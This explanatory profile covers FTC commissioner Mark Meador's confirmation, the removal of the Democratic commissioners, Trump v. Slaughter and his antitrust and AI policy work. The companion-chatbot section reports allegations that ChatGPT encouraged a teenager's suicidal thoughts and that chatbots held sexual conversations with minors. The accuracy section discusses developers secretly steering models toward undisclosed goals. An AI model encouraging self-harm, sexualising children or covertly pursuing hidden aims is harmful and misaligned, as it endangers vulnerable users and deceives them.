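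Meador was more guarded about pharmacy benefit managers (PBMs) than his record would suggest. He assured Lisa Blunt Rochester and Luján that he would enforce competition law throughout health care. Cantwell then described her bill with the Republican Chuck Grassley to outlaw spread pricing, as Meador had proposed in his 2011 article. He said he first wanted to see the final report of the FTC's 6(b) study of PBMs, in which the agency orders companies to supply information without alleging a violation. He had been writing about PBMs since law school, he said, but the industry had changed a lot since then. It was reasonable to wait for evidence he had lacked as a student, but this also meant he didn't have to tell Cantwell whether he still held his old view.

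Meador knew much less about the consumer protection half of the job. Markey wrote the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. The FTC enforces it. Markey said Meador had acknowledged in their meeting that he was "not that familiar" with the law. Meador did not dispute this, and promised to learn the law quickly and enforce it strictly. His unfamiliarity is surprising because he had campaigned for new legislation on children's online safety and called protecting children one of the agency's "highest callings". He also told Duckworth that he hadn't read the FTC's 2023 policy statement on biometric data.

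### What he said about artificial intelligence

Before his nomination, Meador had taken part in panels on AI and education and on AI's wider challenges. Senators asked him about AI at the hearing and in written questions, which he had until 3 March to answer. His most consistent position was that the FTC should start with existing law. When John Hickenlooper raised deepfake pornography and the power of large technology companies, Meador said that AI was already being used to "turbocharge" unfair and deceptive practices, which the agency could police under the laws it had. He said he would go back to Congress if the agency found a harm it could not address.

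He gave similar answers about fraud and protecting children, none of which included a specific proposal. When Klobuchar asked about criminals who clone a person's voice from a few seconds of audio, he promised to be vigilant and to review the FTC's tools and resources. He told Brian Schatz that the agency should fully enforce its existing powers against every form of fraud. When Blunt Rochester asked about AI scams aimed at older people, he called protecting them an "incredibly important mission". He wrote to Moran that protecting children was of the utmost importance, especially as attempts to exploit them were "turbocharged by AI".

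Schmitt asked how to avoid "woke AI", mentioning images of a black George Washington. Meador said the best thing the FTC could do was to keep AI markets competitive, so that consumers who disliked one product could switch to another. This would work reasonably well for someone choosing a chatbot, but it would do little for a job applicant whom an employer's software rejects unfairly, because the employer chooses the software.

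Markey asked about that second kind of bias in hiring, health care, education and criminal justice. He also asked whether companies must test their algorithms and facial recognition systems. In nine of eleven written answers on AI and algorithms, Meador promised to protect consumers and promote "a vibrant and competitive AI ecosystem", and did not say whether he thought biased AI was a problem. He said the FTC's duty to prevent unfair and deceptive practices extended to AI markets, but did not say whether the agency could act against algorithmic discrimination as such. On orders that make companies delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data, he said remedies should be "effective and appropriate".

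Klobuchar asked whether he shared the concerns in a recent FTC staff report about large technology companies' investments in AI developers. He did not comment on the report, but said that protecting competition in AI was essential to American leadership, and that this should be done through merger review and cases against anticompetitive conduct. She also asked whether it could be unlawful to train AI on journalists' work without paying them and then compete with them. He declined to prejudge the question. Jacky Rosen linked AI to surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to set a different price for each customer, and asked him to support publishing the comments the FTC had collected on the practice. He agreed only to study the subject with the staff.

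When John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, asked how he would approach regulation, Meador endorsed the principles that Vice President JD Vance had set out at the Paris AI summit on 11 February. Vance had argued that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off, and that American AI should lead the world, stay free of ideological bias and create jobs for workers. Meador wrote "Yes" when asked whether he would work with the committee on a "light-touch, pro-innovation" law. He also told Moran that America must be the leader in AI.

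These commitments are consistent if the FTC limits itself to fraud, deception and monopoly under laws that apply to every industry. They are harder to reconcile when a product harms children without deceiving anyone. The FTC would then have to decide what counts as unfair, and a company could fairly call that decision a new regulation. Meador hinted to Thune how he might proceed when he called the 6(b) study an "incredibly valuable tool" for understanding markets before acting.

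### The firings and the floor vote

The Senate Commerce Committee approved Meador by 20 votes to 8 (*Commerce Committee Approves 14 Bills and Advances Two Nominations*). Five of its thirteen Democrats joined the Republicans: Klobuchar, Rosen, Hickenlooper, Kim and Tammy Baldwin. Cantwell said she voted no because Meador had "hedged" on illegal orders (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell to Vote NO on FTC Nom*, 2025).

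Six days later Trump dismissed Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the FTC's two Democrats. The White House told them by email that their service was "inconsistent with my Administration's policies", according to Axios' *Trump fires Democratic FTC commissioners* (2025). The White House did not allege any of the FTC Act's grounds for removal in the email.

The administration based its case on Article II of the Constitution, which vests executive power in the president. On this view, officials who use that power must answer to the president, who answers to the voters, so the president must be able to remove them. *Humphrey's Executor* had allowed Congress to limit the president's power to remove FTC commissioners because the justices of 1935 saw the agency's work as closer to that of a legislature or a court. According to the email, the precedent did not protect the two commissioners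 because the FTC now exercised "substantial executive power". The agency can, for example, sue companies in federal court and seek penalties. The Associated Press (2025) reported that Ferguson said he had no doubts about the president's authority.

Slaughter and Bedoya called the dismissals illegal. Slaughter said Trump was afraid of what she would tell the American people, according to Bloomberg Government's *Democratic FTC Commissioners Sacked by Trump Administration*. On 21 March more than a dozen public interest groups sent a letter urging senators to reject Meador, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Confirms Trump Nominee Mark Meador to FTC on Party-Line Vote*. Public Knowledge led the effort, although it had backed the digital advertising bill that Meador worked on for Lee.

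Klobuchar (2025), in *Confirmation of Mark Meador*, said she still respected Meador's qualifications and had supported him in committee because he favoured strong antitrust enforcement, but would not vote for any new commissioner until Slaughter and Bedoya returned. She argued that the Supreme Court had upheld the FTC's structure for 90 years and had left removal protections for multimember commissions in place when it struck down those for agencies with a single head. The Court rejected her reading in June 2026, when it overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026).

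Klobuchar also opposed the dismissals on practical grounds. Trump could already choose the chairman, and Meador's arrival would have given Republicans a three-to-two majority without any dismissals. The two Democrats could not have outvoted the Republicans on their own, but they could have exposed back-room deals in their dissents or persuaded one Republican to join them. She added that a president who could fire Democrats at will could also fire a Republican who resisted an illegal order.

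Klobuchar also cited a case about insulin prices. Both remaining Republicans had recused themselves from it, so after the firings nobody was left to hear it. Ferguson then reversed his recusal and became the only decision-maker, despite what she called a known conflict of interest. The case shows the problem with having too few commissioners, but it is an awkward reason to oppose Meador, since adding another might have helped.

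Opponents of the firings had a better reason to withhold their votes, because confirming Meador made it safer for the FTC to carry on without the Democrats. McDowell and Gorecki pointed out that a third Republican would protect the FTC's decisions if Slaughter and Bedoya won in court. If the two Democrats were legally still commissioners, two Republican votes would not be a majority of four, but three would be a majority of five.

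The Senate confirmed him along party lines, with four senators not voting. All five Democrats who had supported him in committee voted against him. The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, nevertheless welcomed the result in *With Meador Confirmed, FTC is Back to Five Person Commission* (2025). It still counted Slaughter and Bedoya as commissioners and called for their return. Ferguson described Meador as "a great asset to the Trump-Vance FTC", and six days later Meador took the oath and joined an all-Republican commission.

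## What has he done as a commissioner?

### From three commissioners to two

Meador joined two other Republicans, Chairman Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, on the commission in April 2025, a month after Trump removed its Democrats. Holyoak left in November 2025 and became the US attorney for Utah. When the Senate Commerce Committee held an oversight hearing in April 2026, Ferguson and Meador were the only commissioners left to testify (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*).

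In principle, Meador has more power on a two-member commission than he would on a full one, because a proposal needs a majority and he can block it by voting no. But if he and Ferguson agree, no other commissioner is left to publish a dissent, and if either recuses himself, the other decides alone.

Trump nominated David MacNeil, the chief executive of the car accessories company WeatherTech, to one of the empty seats but withdrew the nomination in November 2026. *FTC's Mufarrige nominated to be commissioner* (Appel, 2026) reported on 10 November that Trump had chosen Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection work. *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing* (Godoy, 2026) reported that the Senate had scheduled his hearing for 1 December and that the administration wants a vote before Democrats take control of Congress in January. Mufarrige would be the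 third Republican, the most that the law allows.

### Trump v. Slaughter and his own seat

Rebecca Slaughter, one of the dismissed Democrats, sued to get her job back and won in two lower courts. In September 2025 Chief Justice John Roberts put the second ruling on hold, which kept her out of office while the case continued. Alvaro Bedoya, the other Democrat, resigned and took another job.

The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Roberts wrote for six justices that the president may remove officials who exercise executive power (Smith, 2026). The Court accepted the administration's argument about accountability and supported it with history. Many early state governors could act only with a council's consent, and the framers of the Constitution put one president in charge because they had seen how weak this made the governors.

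Meador's term runs to September 2031, but any president can now dismiss him for any reason. The president who takes office in January 2029 will have more than two and a half years to do so before the term ends. At the April hearing, Senator Ben Ray Luján asked whether Meador and Ferguson would accept dismissal by a future Democratic president, and Lima-Strong reports that both said they would.

In *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, Branch (2026) argues that the president's power to dismiss commissioners matters even if no president uses it again. Commissioners choose which cases to bring and how to interpret vague words such as "unfair", and they now do so knowing that their jobs depend on the president's confidence. Holyoak thought the agency had already changed. At a Federalist Society event in August, she said Ferguson had led the FTC for 18 months "under a unitary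 executive", meaning that the president controls the whole executive branch (Deseret News, 2026).

Ferguson told senators in April that White House officials had not asked him to take up or drop any case, though he had discussed policy with them. That doesn't refute Branch's argument, which is about decisions commissioners make without being asked. His argument is also hard to test on Meador, who promised before his confirmation to advance the president's agenda.

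### A conservative case against bigness

Two weeks after taking office, Meador published a long account of his views, *Antitrust Policy for the Conservative* (Meador, 2025). He begins by arguing that many conservatives are inconsistent, because they distrust big government on the grounds that concentrated power corrupts but treat the same worry about big companies as taboo. He applies the phrase "Big is bad" to both. He accepts that large firms can have lower costs, but he worries about the power that often comes with size, and about how a company gets and keeps that power.

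Libertarians usually answer that companies cannot use force or change anyone's legal rights, and that people deal with them voluntarily. Meador replies that a company can cut a person off from commerce, speech or a bank account without using force. He says dealings with a monopolist are not voluntary, because the customer has no meaningful alternative. He also argues that the rights the state promises mean little if it lets private companies override them. His point about alternatives applies to monopolies but not to most large companies, which have competitors. Meador does not claim that size alone is illegal. He criticises progressives for attributing that view to Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote that the Sherman Act contained no ban on "mere size".

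The consumer welfare standard owes most to Robert Bork, a judge and legal scholar who argued in 1978 that antitrust law should serve consumer welfare alone. Meador agrees with Bork that judges should not weigh consumers' interests against political goals such as protecting small-town shops, because the Constitution leaves such choices to Congress. But Bork also equated consumer welfare with economic efficiency and said Congress had intended this in 1890. Meador disputes this account and calls Bork a "failed historian". He relies on Robert Lande, a legal scholar who found that the law's supporters had complained of "extortion" and "robbery" by the trusts, and had wanted to stop monopolies from taking money from consumers.

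The difference can decide a case. Suppose two manufacturers merge, save $10 million a year in costs and charge their customers $6 million more for the same quantity of goods. Bork would count the country as $10 million better off and treat the $6 million as a transfer from customers to shareholders. Lande would say the customers' $6 million is the loss that Congress wanted to prevent.

Critics have mostly attacked the slogan. Reason's *Trump's Antitrust Enforcer Says 'Big Is Bad'* accused Meador of asking conservatives to sacrifice Americans' economic well-being to break up large businesses. In a March 2026 speech, *America First Antitrust*, Meador praised Theodore Roosevelt as a defender of fair competition. Two weeks later a critic in RealClearMarkets (2026) wrote that Meador would abandon "antitrust's only coherent limiting principle" and invite politicised enforcement. The critic cited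 Walmart, which progressives once attacked for its size although economists had linked its growth to lower prices and more choice.

This is unfair to the paper in one respect, because Lande's version of consumer welfare would also count Walmart's low prices in the company's favour. The warning about politics is harder to answer, because Meador's limits apply mainly to judges. Enforcers, who now answer to the president, choose whom to investigate before a judge is involved.

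Meador has said that officials like him are neither empowered nor equipped to manage the economy (Marx, 2026, *Pursuing illegal practices main antitrust-enforcement goal, US FTC's Meador says*). On the same day in March 2026, he defended break-ups as often the "cleanest" remedy (Koenig, 2026, *FTC's Meador Says Breakups Not So 'Extreme'*). These statements are consistent because a company that has been split up needs less supervision than one that must follow a court's rules for years. But six months later, Judge Leonie Brinkema declined to order the break-up of Google's advertising business that Lee's bill had sought.

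### Section 5 and the attack on Khan

If the FTC is no longer independent, it needs another reason to exist alongside the Antitrust Division. Meador offered one in a speech on 14 September 2026, saying the FTC should make much more use of Section 5's ban on unfair methods of competition, including against conduct that the older antitrust laws do not reach.

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans monopolisation and agreements that restrain trade. The Clayton Act of 1914 bans mergers and practices such as exclusive dealing that may substantially lessen competition. The Antitrust Division can enforce both, and private parties can sue under them for three times their losses. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, which covers whatever violates the Sherman Act and some conduct that doesn't. If a truck rental company proposes to its main competitor that both raise their prices, and the competitor refuses, they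 have made no agreement, so the Sherman Act's ban on agreements does not apply. The FTC can still treat the proposal itself as an unfair method of competition.

The FTC has rarely used its standalone authority under Section 5, according to Law360's *FTC's Meador Wants To Reassert Standalone Authority*. Keith (2026), in *FTC's Mark Meador Takes a Few Jabs at Lina Khan*, reported Meador's explanation that the agency's leaders had focused on defending its independence and preferred cases with "comparatively clear paths to victory". As a result, its competition work came to resemble the Antitrust Division's, and it never gave businesses clear guidance on what Section 5 prohibits. Meador wants the agency to bring harder cases so that the results gradually establish rules.

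He also wants more industry studies, which the FTC conducts under Section 6 of the same act. He said the agency's investigations and studies between 1918 and 1998 had helped lead to at least 15 federal laws, including the Robinson-Patman Act and the children's privacy law COPPA.

The proposal supplies an argument against Lee's One Agency Act, which Meador had declined to oppose as a nominee, because two agencies are easier to justify if they do different work. But businesses have good reason to worry about a law whose meaning becomes clear only as the FTC sues people under it. Building rules this way also takes years of consistent effort, and *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission*, a Law360 article by lawyers at the firm Wiley, notes that presidential control makes enforcement more responsive to changes of administration. A new president's commissioners could abandon the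 project, although any court victories would remain as precedents.

In the same speech Meador accused Lina Khan, who formerly chaired the FTC, of "subordinating its mission to her own ambitions" and mismanaging its resources at the expense of its work on competition. He presented her tenure as an example of what was wrong with independence, saying that "independent" had become "an excuse for incompetence".

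Khan is a poor example for that argument. Biden made her chair and could have given the post to another commissioner at any time without dismissing her from the FTC, but he kept her as chair until he left office, so more presidential control would probably have changed little. She had also tried to revive Section 5. In 2021 her commission withdrew an Obama-era policy that limited its use, and in 2022 it adopted a much broader one. The law firm Proskauer notes that Khan and Meador both reject the older focus on efficiency, which Meador calls "deeply unconservative" when it becomes obsessive. ITIF's *Toward a Truly “America First” Antitrust* (2025), a technology policy think tank's reply to a later article by Meador, treats the populist right and the progressive left as sharing one "dangerous overreaction". That overstates the similarity, because Meador rejects the progressives' readiness to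 presume harm from market structure. Even so, his disagreement with Khan seems to be more about how she ran the agency than about the extent of its powers.

Meador's main request to Congress on consumer protection has been to restore the FTC's power to recover money for consumers. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act allows the agency to seek court orders against illegal conduct, and for decades the FTC also used it to obtain refunds. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the section does not authorise this. Meador told the April hearing that he thought the ruling was correct but that it left the agency working "with one hand tied behind our back". He cited a case that the FTC and Utah brought against Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, over child sexual abuse material and other material posted without consent. They won restrictions on the company's conduct but could not obtain what he said would have been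 millions of dollars for the victims.

Senator Maria Cantwell supports restoring the power. She said the FTC had returned more than $11 billion to consumers from 2016 to 2020 but only $2 billion since the ruling. Ferguson claimed $3.2 billion for the past year alone, so he and Cantwell cannot have been counting the same payments.

### Companion chatbots

On 11 September 2025 the FTC opened a 6(b) study of chatbots that act as companions, focusing on children and teenagers. It sent orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta Platforms and its subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*).

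According to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots* (2025), the companies had to explain how they make money from users' engagement, develop and approve chatbot characters, and test for harm before and after release. They also had to explain what they do to limit use by children and to tell parents about the risks.

Meador explained his support for the study in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025), which begins with Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. A lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Meador also cited newspaper reports that several companies' chatbots had held sexual conversations with underage users. He argued that familiar internet platforms have known risks and offer parental controls, whereas these chatbots pose a threat "of a wholly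 new order". He still considered them "products like any other" under the law, and said the FTC should not hesitate to act if the facts showed a violation.

His support was consistent with his praise for 6(b) studies as a nominee, and the statement was much more specific than his earlier answers on AI. But he did not say which part of the law a harmful chatbot would violate. A company that never promised safety may not have deceived anyone. The FTC would then have to show that the product was unfair, meaning that it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the product's benefits. The FTC would have a strong case that the injury is not reasonably avoidable if children do not understand the risk and their parents do not know about it.

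Later that month, Meador told an audience that chatbots that advise children on suicide raise "novel consumer protection issues the commission can't ignore", according to AdExchanger. In April 2026 he told senators it was "fantastic and critical" to have the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI deepfakes.

He has also complained about short-form video. Techdirt's *Can You Trust Mark Meador?* responded that he wanted to replace consumer welfare with a "moral-welfare standard", under which markets provide what people ought to want. The criticism is reasonable when adults choose for themselves, but it does not address his argument about children, whom the law has long treated differently.

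The study has had few visible results. In July 2026, PPC Land, a trade news site, reviewed the FTC's work on AI and mentioned the orders but no resulting report or lawsuit. Such studies are often slow. At the April hearing, Cantwell asked for the final report on surveillance pricing, a year after the FTC published its first summaries. Ferguson could not give a date, and Meador said he looked forward to seeing the report.

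### The statement on AI accuracy

The commission moved faster on political bias. On 1 July 2026, two days after *Trump v. Slaughter*, it proposed a policy statement on "the suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The vote was 2 to 0. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that the two Republican commissioners cast the votes, so Meador voted yes.

According to PPC Land, the argument is that AI companies advertise their products as trying to give the best and most accurate answer, so a company that secretly trains a model to put another goal first, such as correcting what its developers regard as historical injustices, may be deceiving its customers. Ordinary mistakes do not count as deception. A company may pursue other goals if it discloses them prominently, but a line in the terms of service is not enough.

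In the statement, the commission applies this reasoning to a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, due to take effect in January 2027. It argues that a developer could distort accurate results to avoid liability for uneven outcomes between groups, and would deceive users if it did so without telling them. The commission concludes that Section 5 overrides state laws that directly conflict with it. Trump had ordered the FTC in December 2025 to address the subject.

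No court has accepted this theory, and Branch points out that the FTC has traditionally enforced consumer law alongside the states. To override Colorado's law on this ground, the FTC would have to show that a company could not obey both laws. But the statement says that disclosure satisfies the federal one, so a developer could obey both by adjusting its results for Colorado and telling its users.

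This was a change of approach for Meador. As a nominee, he recommended competition as the answer to "woke AI" and took no position on algorithmic discrimination. He has now voted for federal scrutiny of how developers steer their models and against a state's attempt to deal with discrimination. The vote fits his promise to start from existing law, but it is harder to describe as the light touch he endorsed to Senator John Thune.

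### Cases close to his earlier work

Meador's years in private practice make it risky to treat every commission decision as his. In May 2025 the FTC dropped a Robinson-Patman case, filed under Khan, that accused Pepsi of giving Walmart better terms than other grocers. Meador may have had to recuse himself, because he had advised the National Grocers Association, whose members compete with Walmart. If he did take part, the dismissal looks like a reversal, since he had called the failure to enforce the act lawless. Cantwell criticised the dismissal at the April hearing but did not say whether he took part. She noted that it came shortly after Pepsi made a large contribution to the president. A more ordinary explanation is that Ferguson had opposed the lawsuit when the FTC filed it.

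Meador was president of the Fan Fairness Coalition until 2024, and that year he called for Live Nation to be broken up. The FTC has since sued the company over alleged deceptive practices, according to Godoy. That case is separate from the monopoly case. Meador told senators in April that action against misleading ticketing was one of the commission's achievements, so he clearly approved of the policy. Here too, his approval does not establish that he voted on the lawsuit.

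On the day of the hearing, the FTC also filed a settlement with large advertising firms that Senator Ted Cruz said had colluded to boycott conservative news sites. As a nominee, Meador had suggested a similar theory about platforms. He had a possible conflict of interest here too, because his former client Rumble had itself sued in 2024 over an alleged advertising boycott.

Ferguson told the same hearing that a settlement with one of the largest pharmacy benefit managers would impose new rules on pricing and transparency and protect community pharmacists from abusive payment practices. In his 2011 article, Meador had asked Congress for rules on pricing and pharmacy payments, but Ferguson did not say whether Meador had any part in the settlement.
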